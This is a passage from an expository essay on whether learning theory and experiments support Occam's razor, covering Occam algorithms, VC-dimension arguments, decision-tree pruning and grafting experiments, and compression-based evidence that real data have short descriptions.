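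Finding the shortest hypothesis that fits the examples is computationally intractable for some classes, so Blumer and colleagues allow longer ones. Their "Occam algorithm" may return a fitting hypothesis of up to L^c × n^a bits, where L is the length of the target function's description, n is the number of examples, c is at least 1 and a is less than 1. For example, if L = 20, c = 1 and a = 1/2, the algorithm may use 2,000 bits to fit 10,000 labels. Because a is less than 1, the hypothesis must be much shorter than a list of the labels once there are enough examples, so a learner that merely stores its examples does not qualify.

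Herrmann's "anti-Occam" algorithm considers the same number of hypotheses but picks the most complex ones in the class. The same proof gives the same guarantee. Herrmann concludes that neither theorem justifies a preference, because if the first justified preferring simple hypotheses, the second would justify preferring complex ones. In a longer summary, Herrmann attributes the success of both algorithms to an unstated assumption that the learner can be sure of finding an approximately correct hypothesis in its restricted class. This requires the hypotheses in the full class to be similar to one another in a certain way.

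Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, object that the anti-Occam algorithm is not well defined. The hypotheses in a class may have infinitely many descriptions, in which case none is the most complex. One could keep only the shortest description of each hypothesis, but finding it is intractable for some classes. Shalizi, who sympathizes with much of their paper, calls this objection unfair, because the anti-Occam algorithm is well defined but depends on how one represents the hypotheses, as do the original Occam algorithms. Shalizi seems to be right. For instance, there are finitely many decision trees over seven yes-or-no features that test no feature twice along a branch, so some of them are the largest. Keinath-Esmail and Louis say that their objection is not fatal to Herrmann's argument, which needs only some small class chosen without regard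 to simplicity.

Their other objection is stronger. An Occam algorithm does not need Herrmann's similarity assumption, because its length limit is never below L, so its class always includes the target function. A class of complex hypotheses can easily leave out the target function. Including every hypothesis above a certain length would reduce that risk but make the class far too large. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs and 2^1,048,576 functions, and leaving out the short ones hardly reduces that number. For an error of 10 percent, the bound would require about 6.9 million examples, over six times the number of possible inputs.

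Keinath-Esmail and Louis conclude that short hypotheses are a practical place to start when a learner knows little about the target. Description length has a natural minimum, and the learner can raise the length limit step by step until its hypothesis class includes the target.

This asymmetry is real, but it supports simplicity less than it may seem to. The class is sure to include the target only because it grows with the length of the target's description. A typical function of 20 features takes about a million bits to describe, so an Occam algorithm would also need more examples to learn it than there are inputs. It needs few examples only if the target's description is short, which is the conditional reading again. Keinath-Esmail and Louis also grant that any other discrete quantity with a lowest value could replace length. A learner can work through a list of hypotheses in any order,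 and it will need few examples if the target comes early. An infinite list has no longest hypothesis to start with, but it can start with any finite number of long ones.

Herrmann had remarked that it would be more interesting to prove the converse, that every learnable class has an Occam algorithm. Board and Pitt proved part of this in 1990, for classes where changing a hypothesis's labels on a finite list of inputs gives another hypothesis in the class. The length of their algorithm's hypotheses depended on the permitted chance of failure. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence. Keinath-Esmail and Louis do not regard the result as evidence for Occam's razor. It shows that an Occam algorithm exists for such a class, but does not show whether that algorithm learns any better than other methods.

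The two sides therefore agree on the main question. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that Occam algorithms give no reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be right, and they credit Pearl with saying so first. They regard the remarks about Occam's razor in the 1987 paper as "decorative prose", which scientists add for context and do not expect anyone to examine closely. Manfred Warmuth, one of the paper's four authors, later described Occam algorithms as choosing from a "small" class and did not mention simplicity.

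### Searching too much

If the number of hypotheses is what matters, a learner that tries more of them should be more likely to find one that fits the training data by chance. Suppose coin tosses decide every label, so that any rule has an error of 50 percent on new data. On 100 training examples, one random rule will get about 50 wrong, the best of 1,024 random rules about 34, and the best of a million about 26. Trying more rules lowers the training error of the best one, but its error on new data stays at 50 percent.

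Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found a similar effect on real data. Most programs that learn rules search locally, trying small changes to the current rule and choosing the most promising one. When Quinlan and Cameron-Jones made the search more extensive, the rules it found predicted less accurately on many datasets. They proposed starting with a narrow search and widening it in stages, with a test for when to stop.

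Oversearching is a problem for the second razor because a longer search can also find a shorter rule. A short rule found after a million attempts may be less trustworthy than a longer one found among the first ten. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos turned this idea into a method that estimates a hypothesis's error from the steps of the search that led to it. Two versions significantly improved the accuracy of a rule learner. The same hypothesis can therefore have different expected errors depending on how the learner arrived at it, which Domingos calls seemingly paradoxical. The rule's actual error is the same in both cases, but its good fit to the training data is weaker evidence after a long search.

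The simple bound depends on how many hypotheses the learner could have returned across all possible samples of a given size, not on how many it tried. A learner that tries only ten hypotheses on the data it receives might have tried ten others on different data. The number it could have returned is often far larger than the number it tried, which is one reason why bounds based on the whole class can be much too pessimistic.

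### Sterkenburg's defence of simple classes

Sterkenburg accepts the criticism for individual hypotheses, but argues that learning theory still supports a preference for simple hypothesis classes. A class is simple in this sense if it has low capacity, as measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines can divide three mangoes into good and bad in all eight ways if the mangoes do not lie on one line in the colour-softness square. No set of four mangoes can be divided in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3.

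Capacity can differ sharply from other measures of simplicity, such as the number of parameters. The class of rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(αx) has one adjustable parameter, α, but its VC dimension is infinite, because tuning α can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen inputs. Domingos took such cases to show that capacity does not measure simplicity. Sterkenburg replies that a class able to fit almost anything is complex in a legitimate sense. Capacity also has an advantage over description length, because it does not change when the same hypotheses are rewritten in another language.

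The argument uses the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory. A class of hypotheses is learnable if, given enough examples, whatever their source, some method will probably return a hypothesis almost as good as the best in the class. According to the theorem, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed for the same guarantee grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

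Sterkenburg calls the resulting argument "means-ends". People come to a learning problem with some knowledge of it and want a method that uses that knowledge reliably. To guarantee reliability, they must express what they know as a class of hypotheses with finite capacity, and the lower the capacity, the stronger the guarantee. They therefore have a reason to choose the simplest class that their knowledge allows. The argument does not require the target function to be simple.

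The advice would make no sense without the reference to knowledge, because the simplest possible class contains a single hypothesis, which leaves the learner nothing to learn. The error of the chosen hypothesis is the error of the best hypothesis in the class plus how much worse the chosen one is. Lower capacity gives a better guarantee on that second part, but a smaller class may leave out all the good hypotheses. For example, a buyer who knows that mangoes are good only at medium softness should not use a single straight line, despite its low capacity, because one line cannot mark off a band in the middle.

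The argument does give a user with little data a non-circular reason to commit to a restrictive class, even if the source is complicated. It also helps to explain why simple hypotheses have a good reputation. There are few short rules, so a limit on length automatically gives a small class. Similarly, polynomials of low degree form classes of lower capacity than polynomials of high degree. But as Sterkenburg says in a follow-up paper, a class with a small number of highly complex hypotheses also has low capacity, so low capacity does not require simplicity.

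That concession gives up the second razor, because the means-ends argument gives no reason to choose the simpler of two hypotheses in the same class with equal training error. The incidental reading is therefore correct for the guarantee on the generalization gap. A learner could replace its short hypotheses with equally many long ones, fixed in advance, and keep the guarantee, but its error would stay low only if the long ones fit the data.

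Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the electrical engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni accept the same theorems but prefer to think of VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity. The advice to keep capacity low is practical under either name, and engineers once followed it. In a 1989 paper on networks that read handwritten digits, Yann LeCun and colleagues wrote that their basic design principle was to reduce the number of free parameters as much as possible without overly reducing the network's computational power.

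Sterkenburg acknowledges that this advice hardly applies to modern deep learning. A network that can fit random labels on all of its training set has a capacity at least as large as that set, so a bound based on capacity alone allows almost any error on new data. A useful guarantee for such a network has to be based on a smaller set than the whole class. One option is to count only the trained networks that compress to a file of a given size. Short descriptions then matter again, because they keep the number of networks low.

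## The decision-tree experiments of the 1990s

The theorems don't settle whether shorter rules predict better on the problems people work on in practice. In the 1990s, several researchers tested this on decision trees, whose size is easy to measure and change.

A decision tree starts with a question about the input, such as "is the mango soft?". Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the label. A learning program usually grows the tree from the top. It picks the question that best separates the labels in the training data, then does the same within each branch until the labels there are all the same or no question helps. Researchers call both questions and leaves nodes, and they measure a tree's size by counting its questions, its leaves or both. Pruning replaces a branch with a single leaf, which takes the most common label among the training examples that reach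 it. This makes the tree smaller but usually increases its errors on the training data.

### Pruning on simple and complex targets

In the early 1990s most researchers pruned their decision trees, because an unpruned tree tends to fit chance patterns in the training data. *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias* (Schaffer, 1993) argued that pruning is an inductive bias like any other, and that it had worked well because of the problems on which people had tried it.

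Schaffer's inputs had five yes-or-no features, A1 to A5, so there were 32 possible inputs. Each experiment had 25 trials, and each trial used 50 training examples. Noise flipped each label with a probability of 10 percent, so no tree could be more than 90 percent accurate on new examples. One strategy kept the full tree, and the other used cross-validation to decide whether to prune it and how far. The table covers only the trials in which the two strategies produced trees of different accuracy.

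| Target function | Trials with a difference | Pruning did better | Average accuracy, full tree | Average accuracy, pruning strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 18 | 18 | 82.4% | 90.0% |
| A1, or both A2 and A3 | 17 | 16 | 79.6% | 85.4% |
| An odd number of the five features (parity) | 5 | 0 | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| A new random function in each trial | 5 | 1 | 79.0% | 74.5% |

No small decision tree can compute the parity of five features. If a branch doesn't test all five, the inputs that reach its leaf are split evenly between the two labels, so the leaf can do no better than chance. Pruning therefore removes tests that are necessary for accuracy.

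Five trials are not many, but the full tree's advantage became clearer with more label noise, which is surprising because pruning is often recommended as a protection against noise. When noise flipped a quarter of the labels, the full tree was better in all 17 parity trials that showed a difference, and in 12 of 13 with random functions. Adding noise to the features could reverse this result. With random functions and a fifth of the labels flipped, pruning was better in 14 of 20 trials when each feature was also flipped with a probability of 20 percent.

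The result also depends on how the inputs are described. Suppose we replace the five features with five new ones, the last of which is "yes" whenever an odd number of the old ones are. The new features contain the same information, but a tree can now compute parity with one question, and pruning helps. Schaffer also tried the reverse, randomly assigning new descriptions to the 32 inputs so that the target A1 usually no longer had a small tree. The full tree was then better in all seven trials that showed a difference.

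These experiments show that pruning does not help on every problem, but they test the second razor only indirectly. The razor compares hypotheses with equal training error, and a pruned tree usually fits the training data worse, which could explain why it is sometimes less accurate than the full tree. With random functions, the full tree's advantage came from memorizing labels, since a sample of 50 contains on average about 80 percent of the 32 possible inputs, and no strategy can beat chance on the rest. *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias* (Wolpert, 1993) proved formally that Schaffer's contentions were valid but advised caution in interpreting some of the experiments.

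In *Sparse Data and the Effect of Overfitting Avoidance in Decision Tree Induction*, Schaffer found that the effect of pruning also depends on how much training data there is relative to the complexity of the target. With five examples, for instance, the standard methods cannot grow a tree with more than five leaves, so if the target needs fifty, the tree is too small even before pruning.

### Every tree that fits the data

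In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) kept the training error at zero and varied only the size of the tree. Their inputs had five yes-or-no features, and an input was positive if it had both A and B, or all of X, Y and Z. The smallest tree for this target has eight decision nodes. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20 of the 32 inputs as noise-free training data and used a parallel computer to build every tree that fitted them. They excluded trees with any node that failed to split the examples reaching it, or that split examples already sharing a label. They measured off-training-set error by testing the trees on the other 12 inputs.

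On average, trees with five questions had a lower error than trees with four, and trees with seven had a lower error than trees with six. From seven questions to sixteen, the error rose with every question added. The second razor was therefore right over most of the range but wrong among the smallest trees. Large trees did badly partly because there were so many of them. An average of 377 trees with eight questions fitted the data, and about 18 were right on every input. More than 5,000 trees with thirteen questions fitted the data, but only about 67 were right on every input.

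In another experiment, Murphy and Pazzani trained trees on 31 of the 32 inputs. A tree needs at least eight questions to match the target on all 32, so any smaller tree that fits the 31 training examples must be wrong on the remaining input.

One possible explanation is that very small trees fit only unusually uninformative training sets, and any tree grown from such a set would do badly. Murphy and Pazzani found some sign of this, so they grouped the trials by the size of the smallest tree that fitted the training set. When that tree had four or six questions, slightly larger trees still did better. Discarding training sets with an untypical mix of labels or features did not remove the effect either.

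Other results in the same paper favour simplicity. In 1,000 further trials with the same target, the smaller of two randomly chosen trees that fitted the data was more often the more accurate one. Always choosing the smallest tree also beat always choosing a tree some fixed number of questions larger. But a learner could do better still by using the size of the smallest tree to decide what size to choose. In 211 trials the smallest tree had six questions, and a random tree with eight questions had a 56 percent chance of being more accurate than it and a 23 percent chance of being less accurate. In 599 of the 1,000 trials, the best size to choose was above the minimum. These preferences suit this one target, as Murphy and Pazzani acknowledge, and a learner would not know the target beforehand.

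When they made the target simpler, depending on A alone or on A and B, the smallest trees were the most accurate. On a real dataset about landing the space shuttle, error rose steadily with tree size. They concluded that somebody who knows nothing about the target, or about which targets are common, should still prefer simple hypotheses, because so many complex trees fit the data that a general preference for complexity is unlikely to find a good one.

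Murphy followed this up in a 1995 technical report, which Webb (1996) summarizes in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*. A bias towards small trees did well when a small tree best described the target, and likewise for large trees. This is the most telling result of the period because it varies the target while keeping the learner's preference fixed, and "simple" means a small tree for both. It supports the conditional reading over the unconditional one, and later experiments found the same dependence in neural networks.

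Murphy also found that the smallest trees were more accurate than the average tree that fit the training data when the data contained irrelevant features, or unnecessary features closely correlated with the target. A larger tree has more nodes that can test such features. Many real datasets contain some, which may be one reason small trees often do well in practice.

### Webb's grafted trees

Webb wanted to test the second razor on real data by comparing a smaller tree with a larger one that gave every training example the same label. To make the larger tree, Webb added branches to a finished tree only in places where there were no training examples, a procedure called grafting.

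In Webb's illustration, each object has two numerical features, A and B, and there are ten training examples. Three are positive, all with low values of both features, and the other seven are negative. C4.5 separates the two groups with a single test, whether A is at most 5. The resulting tree labels any object with a low A as positive, even if its B is above 5, though no training example has that combination. Yet all five examples with B above 5 are negative. C4.5 does not use this evidence because it stops adding tests once the tree classifies every training example correctly.

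Webb replaced the preference for small trees with the assumption that similar objects probably belong to the same class. An object in the empty corner resembles three positive examples in its value of A and five negative ones in its value of B, so "negative" seems the better guess. The program, C4.5X, applies this idea to each leaf in turn:

1. It finds the range of each numerical feature among the training examples at the leaf.
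2. It looks for thresholds outside that range but inside the region that the leaf covers. The part of the region beyond such a threshold contains no training examples.
3. It goes back to the questions above the leaf and collects the training examples there that lie beyond the same threshold. Each label gets the score (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of these examples and P is the number with that label.
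4. It compares the best score with the score of the leaf's present label, including the one that the same formula gives for the examples at the leaf.
5. If the new score is higher and belongs to a different label, it replaces the leaf with a question at the threshold. The empty side gets the new label, and the occupied side keeps the old one.

In the illustration, the leaf's three positive examples give a score of 4/5, or 0.80, and the five negative examples with B above 5 give 6/7, or about 0.86. The program therefore adds a question about B and labels the corner negative. The added 1 and 2 in the formula pull scores based on few examples towards one half, so five agreeing examples score higher than three.

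Webb tested the program on thirteen datasets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, most of them medical. For each dataset, Webb made 100 random divisions into 80 percent training data and 20 percent test data. Here are five of the results for unpruned trees:

| Dataset | Accuracy before grafting | Accuracy after grafting | Nodes before | Nodes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
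| Cleveland heart disease | 72.8% | 74.4% | 66.7 | 100.2 |
| Glass type | 74.0% | 75.3% | 43.0 | 69.7 |
| Pima diabetes | 70.2% | 71.3% | 164.8 | 238.8 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 94.1% | 94.4% | 38.1 | 64.0 |
| Hypothyroid | 99.51% | 99.46% | 29.4 | 47.5 |

Grafting typically made the trees about 50 percent larger. It raised average accuracy on twelve of the thirteen datasets, and nine of these gains were statistically significant. On the thirteenth, the hypothyroid data, accuracy fell by a tiny but significant amount, which Webb could not explain. Grafting pruned trees also raised average accuracy on the same twelve datasets, six times significantly, and lowered it slightly on the hypothyroid data.

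Webb combined the pruned and unpruned results into 26 comparisons, which overstates the evidence a little because each dataset appears twice. The unpruned trees alone gave nine significant gains and one significant loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result this lopsided would occur about 2 percent of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, though it was never larger than 1.6 percentage points.

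The same figures show that removing nodes also helped. Averaged over the thirteen datasets, pruning alone raised accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points, grafting alone by about 0.7, and pruning followed by grafting by about 1.3. Webb accepted that pruning helped and did not argue for complexity for its own sake in the 1996 paper. In a 1997 follow-up, Webb reported that using both methods gave the best general accuracy. Pruning uses only the examples within a branch, whereas grafting also uses examples from elsewhere in the tree, so the two methods can correct different mistakes.

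Another follow-up in 1999 weakens the case for large trees. Webb introduced a version of grafting that used, for each leaf, only the training examples that failed at most one question on the path to that leaf. This version kept the reduction in error but produced much less complex trees. Most of the nodes the original program added were evidently unnecessary for the gain.

### Domingos's survey and the evidence from ensembles

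Domingos reviewed the arguments and experiments in *Occam's Two Razors* (1998) and in a longer article the next year, and concluded that the second razor fails even as a rule of thumb. A data miner who heard the 1998 talk recalled that some of the normally calm audience began yelling (Abbott Analytics, *In Praise of Simpler Models*, 2006).

Ensembles, sets of hypotheses that vote on each label, were a large part of the case against the razor. In bagging, a program draws many random samples from the training data, grows a tree on each and lets the trees vote. In boosting, it grows the trees one after another and gives more weight to examples that earlier trees got wrong. A vote among a hundred trees is a far longer rule than any one of them, but it usually predicts better. Robert Schapire and colleagues reported in 1997 that error on new data often kept falling as boosting added trees, even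 after the training error had reached zero. In those cases, the larger ensemble was more accurate than a smaller one with the same training error, contrary to the second razor.

The larger ensemble may not be more complex in every sense that matters. Dietterich and Kong point out in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* that voting can reduce variance, the part of the error that comes from a learner's sensitivity to its particular training set. Webb found that the original form of grafting also worked mainly by reducing variance. Changing a few examples can change a single tree a great deal, but it changes a vote among many trees less. The ensemble takes more bits to write down as a list of trees, but its predictions may vary more smoothly from one input to the next than a single tree's, and a count of nodes does not measure this smoothness.

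Domingos advised people to stop relying on simplicity to prevent overfitting and instead use domain constraints, meaning knowledge of the subject that rules out hypotheses. For example, a bank could require that the predicted risk of default never falls as a borrower's debt rises. This constraint removes many hypotheses that might fit the data by chance, and a long rule can satisfy it as easily as a short one. The advice is consistent with the counting theorems, which give better guarantees for smaller hypothesis classes, however long the hypotheses in them are. It is less useful when nobody knows much about the subject, which is when people are most tempted to fall back on simplicity.

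Domingos saw a trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility when people need to understand a model. One way to handle it is to train an accurate ensemble and then fit a single readable tree to its predictions.

### Evidence for small trees

Robert Holte's 1993 study, the best-known result in favor of simplicity, compared very simple rules with the trees of a sophisticated learner on commonly used datasets from the Irvine collection. On many of these, the simple rules came within a few percentage points of the trees. Webb replied that the simple rules never did better than the trees. Holte's result is good evidence that many of the datasets researchers used to test their methods had a simple pattern that accounted for most of what anyone could predict. Preferring simple rules therefore loses little accuracy on such data, but that does not make simple rules more accurate than complex ones.

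Esmeir and Markovitch tested the second razor more directly in their 2007 paper, *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*. They argued that earlier experiments had covered too little to settle the matter. Building every tree that fits is impossible for most real datasets, so they sampled those trees with several methods and measured how size and accuracy were related. Smaller trees were likely to be more accurate, and the relation was statistically significant in most of the domains.

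This is consistent with Webb's result, because the two studies compared different trees. Most large trees that fit a dataset include some tests that contribute nothing, and each test leaves fewer examples for choosing the labels below it. In a grafted tree, each added branch is supported by evidence from elsewhere in the data. A randomly chosen large tree could therefore usually be worse than a small one, even if well-chosen additions usually improve a small tree.

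Researchers still build a preference for small trees into their methods. *REALITrees* (2026) scores each tree by its training errors plus a penalty on the number of leaves. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty and displays trees of different sizes with similar scores, so even a learner with an explicit simplicity bias may have several sizes to choose from. *MurTree* (2020) describes a method that finds the most accurate tree within a size limit, which it treats as a guard against overfitting. It reports experiments meant to show that such trees predict new data better than trees from standard programs. Because the method selects trees for their closer fit to the training data, the comparison provides little evidence about two trees that fit equally well.

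The old experiments also used very small samples. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) warns that results on small datasets often do not carry over to larger ones. Murphy and Pazzani's main experiment used only 20 training examples, and they acknowledged that the small training sets might explain their results.

### Counting bits instead of nodes

Another reply is that critics who counted a tree's nodes measured simplicity badly. In *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction*, Needham and Dowe (2001) instead measured the length of a message that first describes the tree and then uses it to encode the training labels. With this measure, they found empirical support for Occam's razor.

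Trees with the same number of nodes can have different message lengths. *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, a set of teaching notes from Monash University, explains one reason. A yes-or-no feature never needs to be tested twice on the same path, so tests further down have fewer features to choose from and take fewer bits to name. With three features, naming the first takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, the next takes one bit, and the third takes none. A tree that tests all three in a single chain therefore needs about 2.6 bits to name them, while a tree with one test at the top and one on each side below it needs about 3.6, because both lower tests take one bit.

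The labels usually matter more. In a common code that learns the frequency of each label as it goes, a leaf whose n examples all have the same label needs log₂(n + 1) bits to encode those labels. Ten such examples need about 3.5 bits in a single leaf, but ten bits if each has its own leaf. Message length therefore penalizes a tree for basing predictions on very few examples, even if it fits the training data perfectly. Node count treats a leaf with one example the same as a leaf with a hundred.

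*David Dowe's Occam's razor links* describes the finding as showing that the razor works when interpreted as a trade-off between simplicity and fit. This differs somewhat from the second razor, which compares models that fit equally well. It also brings back the question of why the code suits the data. A code corresponds to a prior, so the success of message length is evidence that its prior matched the tasks well. Webb had anticipated this reply. Message-length methods with their usual priors would not add a branch solely because of evidence from neighbouring regions, but Webb's results suggest that adding such branches is often worthwhile.

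### Whether the second razor survives

The number of nodes in a tree cannot affect accuracy by itself, only through the predictions that go with it. Webb gives the example of a rule that covers people aged 20 to 40 and another that covers people aged 20 to 30 or 30 to 40. The second rule is longer, but both label everyone the same way, so their errors must be equal. Grafting changes a tree's size and the evidence behind its predictions at the same time, so the experiment cannot show that larger size caused the improvement. It does show that a smaller tree is not always the better choice.

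Webb's result refutes the second razor as a rule for choosing between trees by node count. Anyone could have run his program without seeing the test data, and on most of the datasets it would have produced a larger tree that fitted the training data equally well and predicted better. A defender can still claim that smaller trees are usually better among all those that fit, and Esmeir and Markovitch's evidence supports this for real data. But learning programs do not pick trees at random, so this weaker claim gives no reason to reject a larger tree when there is specific evidence for its extra branches.

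Node count is a crude measure of simplicity, and these experiments don't show how well better measures would do on real data. Even a better measure would not make the second razor a general principle. In Schaffer's experiments, the same pruning strategy went from harmful to helpful when only the description of the inputs changed. Preferring simplicity by any measure helps only if the targets are simple by that measure, so a defender of simplicity has to show that targets in real data tend to be.

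## The reply that real data have short descriptions

Defenders of simplicity reply that the targets in real data tend to be simple. Nearly every problem in the no-free-lunch average has labels with no pattern, and nobody applies machine learning to such problems. Doctors, engineers and linguists collect data from processes with regularities, and a short program can often capture much of that regularity. If this is true in most fields, a preference for short rules will help in most fields. The preference also does no harm when labels have no pattern, because no learner can predict those labels.

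This reply accepts the conditional reading, that a simplicity bias improves generalization when targets are simple, and adds the empirical claim that real targets nearly always are. It needs both a proof of the conditional and evidence that real targets are simple in the sense the proof uses.

### A free lunch under Solomonoff's prior

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) gave the proof in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. They kept the noise-free setting of the no-free-lunch theorem and changed only how target functions are weighted in the average. Instead of equal weights, they used Solomonoff's universal prior, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This prior gives more weight to targets that short programs can compute.

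Suppose the inputs are all the strings of n bits, each with one of two labels, and the learner sees the labels of all but k inputs. Lattimore and Hutter proved that for any fixed k, once n is large enough, some learner has an expected off-training-set error below 1/2.

If every training label is 1, the learner in the proof predicts 1 for the k unseen inputs. Otherwise it gives all the unseen inputs the same label, whichever has the lower expected error over the remaining targets. The errors of "always 0" and "always 1" add up to one, so the lower expected error is at most 1/2.

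In the special case, 2^k targets fit the training data. One of them is the constant function "always 1", whose program is so short that the function's probability stays above some fixed positive amount q as n grows. The programs for the other targets must also specify where the exceptions are, and their total probability shrinks towards zero as n grows. The learner's expected error is therefore at most (1 − q)/2 plus a term that goes to zero, so it eventually falls below 1/2.

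Lattimore and Hutter call their result "extremely weak". The advantage may be tiny, and the learner has to see almost every input to get it. Still, the result confirms that learners perform equally well only under certain averages, and that an average weighted by the universal prior is not one of them.

### How well the simplest fitting rule predicts

Their second theorem is more useful, and it needs no prior over targets. It concerns a learner that always picks the least complex function that fits its training labels. If the learner sees a small random share of a large set of inputs, and the inputs themselves are easy to describe, then approximately:

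- off-training-set error ≤ 2 × complexity of the target in bits / number of training examples

For example, suppose there are a million inputs, the learner sees 100,000 labels, and the target takes 1,000 bits to describe. The learner will then be wrong on at most about 2 percent of the unseen inputs. If the target's shortest description is a million bits long, the formula gives 2,000 percent, so it puts no limit on the errors. The exact bound also includes constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 bits each.

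The proof shows that too many errors would make it possible to compress a random list. The list has a 1 for each input whose label the learner saw and a 0 for every other input. Because the inputs were selected at random, nobody can shorten this list by much. The learner's function agrees with the target on all the training inputs, so every input where they disagree has a 0. Somebody who had both functions could fill in those zeros without being given them. Describing both functions takes at most twice the complexity of the target, since the learner's function is no more complex than the target. If there were enough errors, leaving out their zeros would save more space than describing the functions takes up, and the list would be compressible.

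The random selection is essential. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the 16 four-bit strings, each labelled with its own first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that the label is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. They think the best possible learner would probably do badly without good training data, even if targets followed Solomonoff's prior.

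The ideal learner is also impossible to run, because no algorithm can compute the complexity it minimizes. Lattimore and Hutter suggest substituting ordinary compression programs, but the theorem does not cover them.

Lattimore and Hutter call the bias towards short descriptions universal because it favours no type of structured problem over another. That is true only up to a constant that depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that, on finite data, the language could be chosen to match any measure of simplicity. Lattimore and Hutter expect the choice among "natural" languages to stop mattering above about 1,000 inputs, but the theorem doesn't determine which languages are natural.

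### Why no short classifier fits random labels

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that real data have short descriptions. Wilson, a co-author, later based an account of deep learning on the paper's claim that networks and real data share a bias towards low complexity.

They start with their own no-free-lunch theorem, for classifiers that assign a probability to each of C possible labels. The cross-entropy of a classifier is the average of −ln(the probability it gave to the correct label), so lower is better, and guessing uniformly gives ln C. Suppose n labels are drawn uniformly at random. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every classifier p satisfies:

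- cross-entropy of p ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/d) + c)

Here K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of p, and c is a small constant that depends on the language. With two classes, guessing takes one bit per label. If there are a million random labels and d is 0.01, no classifier of 10,000 bits can use fewer than about 0.99 bits per label.

The proof uses the classifier to compress the labels. Arithmetic coding encodes the labels using the classifier's probabilities, and it uses few bits for labels to which the classifier gave high probability. Anyone who has the inputs can recover the labels from these bits and the classifier's program. But random labels for n inputs in C classes almost never have a description much shorter than n log₂ C bits, so a classifier can save many bits on the labels only if its program is about as long as the saving. For instance, a network that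 memorizes random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes must take about 166,000 bits to describe.

This theorem is about fitting the given labels, not predicting new ones. Like the earlier counting bounds, it applies equally well to a set of long classifiers, provided the set is just as small. It is useful because it implies that if somebody finds a short classifier that fits a large dataset well, the labels were almost certainly not random.

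### Compressing inputs and labels

Goldblum and colleagues compressed unlabelled data with bzip2, a general-purpose compression program, and added the size of the decompression program to the compressed size. They then shuffled the data at random and compressed them again.

| Dataset | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
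| LibriSpeech (recorded speech) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

If the text had been drawn uniformly at random, the probability of compressing it this far would be less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. The shuffled files make a better comparison, because hardly anyone thought the text was uniformly random. Shuffling more than doubled the compressed size of the text but increased the compressed size of the speech by only 16 percent.

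Compressing a file gives an upper limit on the complexity of its data. If the file doesn't shrink, a better program might still compress it, so compression can support the claim that data are simple but can never refute it. Comparing several compressors helps only a little. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) ranked image datasets by how far they compress and found that rankings from different programs largely agreed, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95. But these programs detect similar kinds of repetition and could all miss the same structure.

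A bigger problem is that inputs can compress well even when their relation to the labels is complex. If somebody labelled a set of plain drawings by tossing a coin, the drawings would compress well, but nobody could learn to predict the labels. Conversely, if somebody labelled each string in a list of random strings with its first bit, the list would not compress, but the rule would be trivial. *Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?* (2025) likewise warns that compressibility and learnability are not equivalent. Lattimore and Hutter avoid the problem by measuring the complexity of the target given the inputs. The problem mostly disappears for language models, because the label is the next word of the text itself.

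Goldblum and colleagues therefore also compressed the labels, using trained networks. They trained only 250 to 5,000 numbers, which determined all the weights of the network, and then rounded those numbers. The total description consisted of the rounded numbers, the labels encoded using the network's predictions, and a program of about 2.5 kilobytes for the architecture and the decoding. They made the classes in the tables equally common, so that always predicting the most frequent label would save nothing. On most of the tables they tried, and on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the total description was far shorter than a plain list of the labels.

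This is better evidence than the compressed text and speech, because it concerns the relation between inputs and labels and uses a code based on the same kind of network that does the learning. The true complexity could be much lower still. The program alone takes 20,000 bits, so even a perfect rule for two equally common classes would not shorten the description of fewer than 20,000 labels. *Requential Coding* (2026) gives a more general reason. A network with billions of weights that has trained on only a few examples must have a short description, but its weights typically aren't mostly zero or otherwise easy to compress. Measuring a network's complexity by compressing its weights can therefore greatly overstate it.

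Selection is harder to correct for. The tables came from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. People seldom publish a table unless they expect its features to predict its labels, so unlearnable problems are probably rare there. A defender can fairly reply that only problems people care about matter, but someone with a new problem does not know whether it resembles the published ones. Goldblum and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure their observations hold for all datasets.

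### Image networks on tables

To find out how general the networks' bias is, Goldblum and colleagues gave tabular data to convolutional networks, which are designed for images. They turned each feature of a table into one pixel of a small picture. In a table for predicting flight delays, for example, each pixel represented one detail of a flight. The networks' design is based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neither is true of these pictures, but the networks still predicted the labels well.

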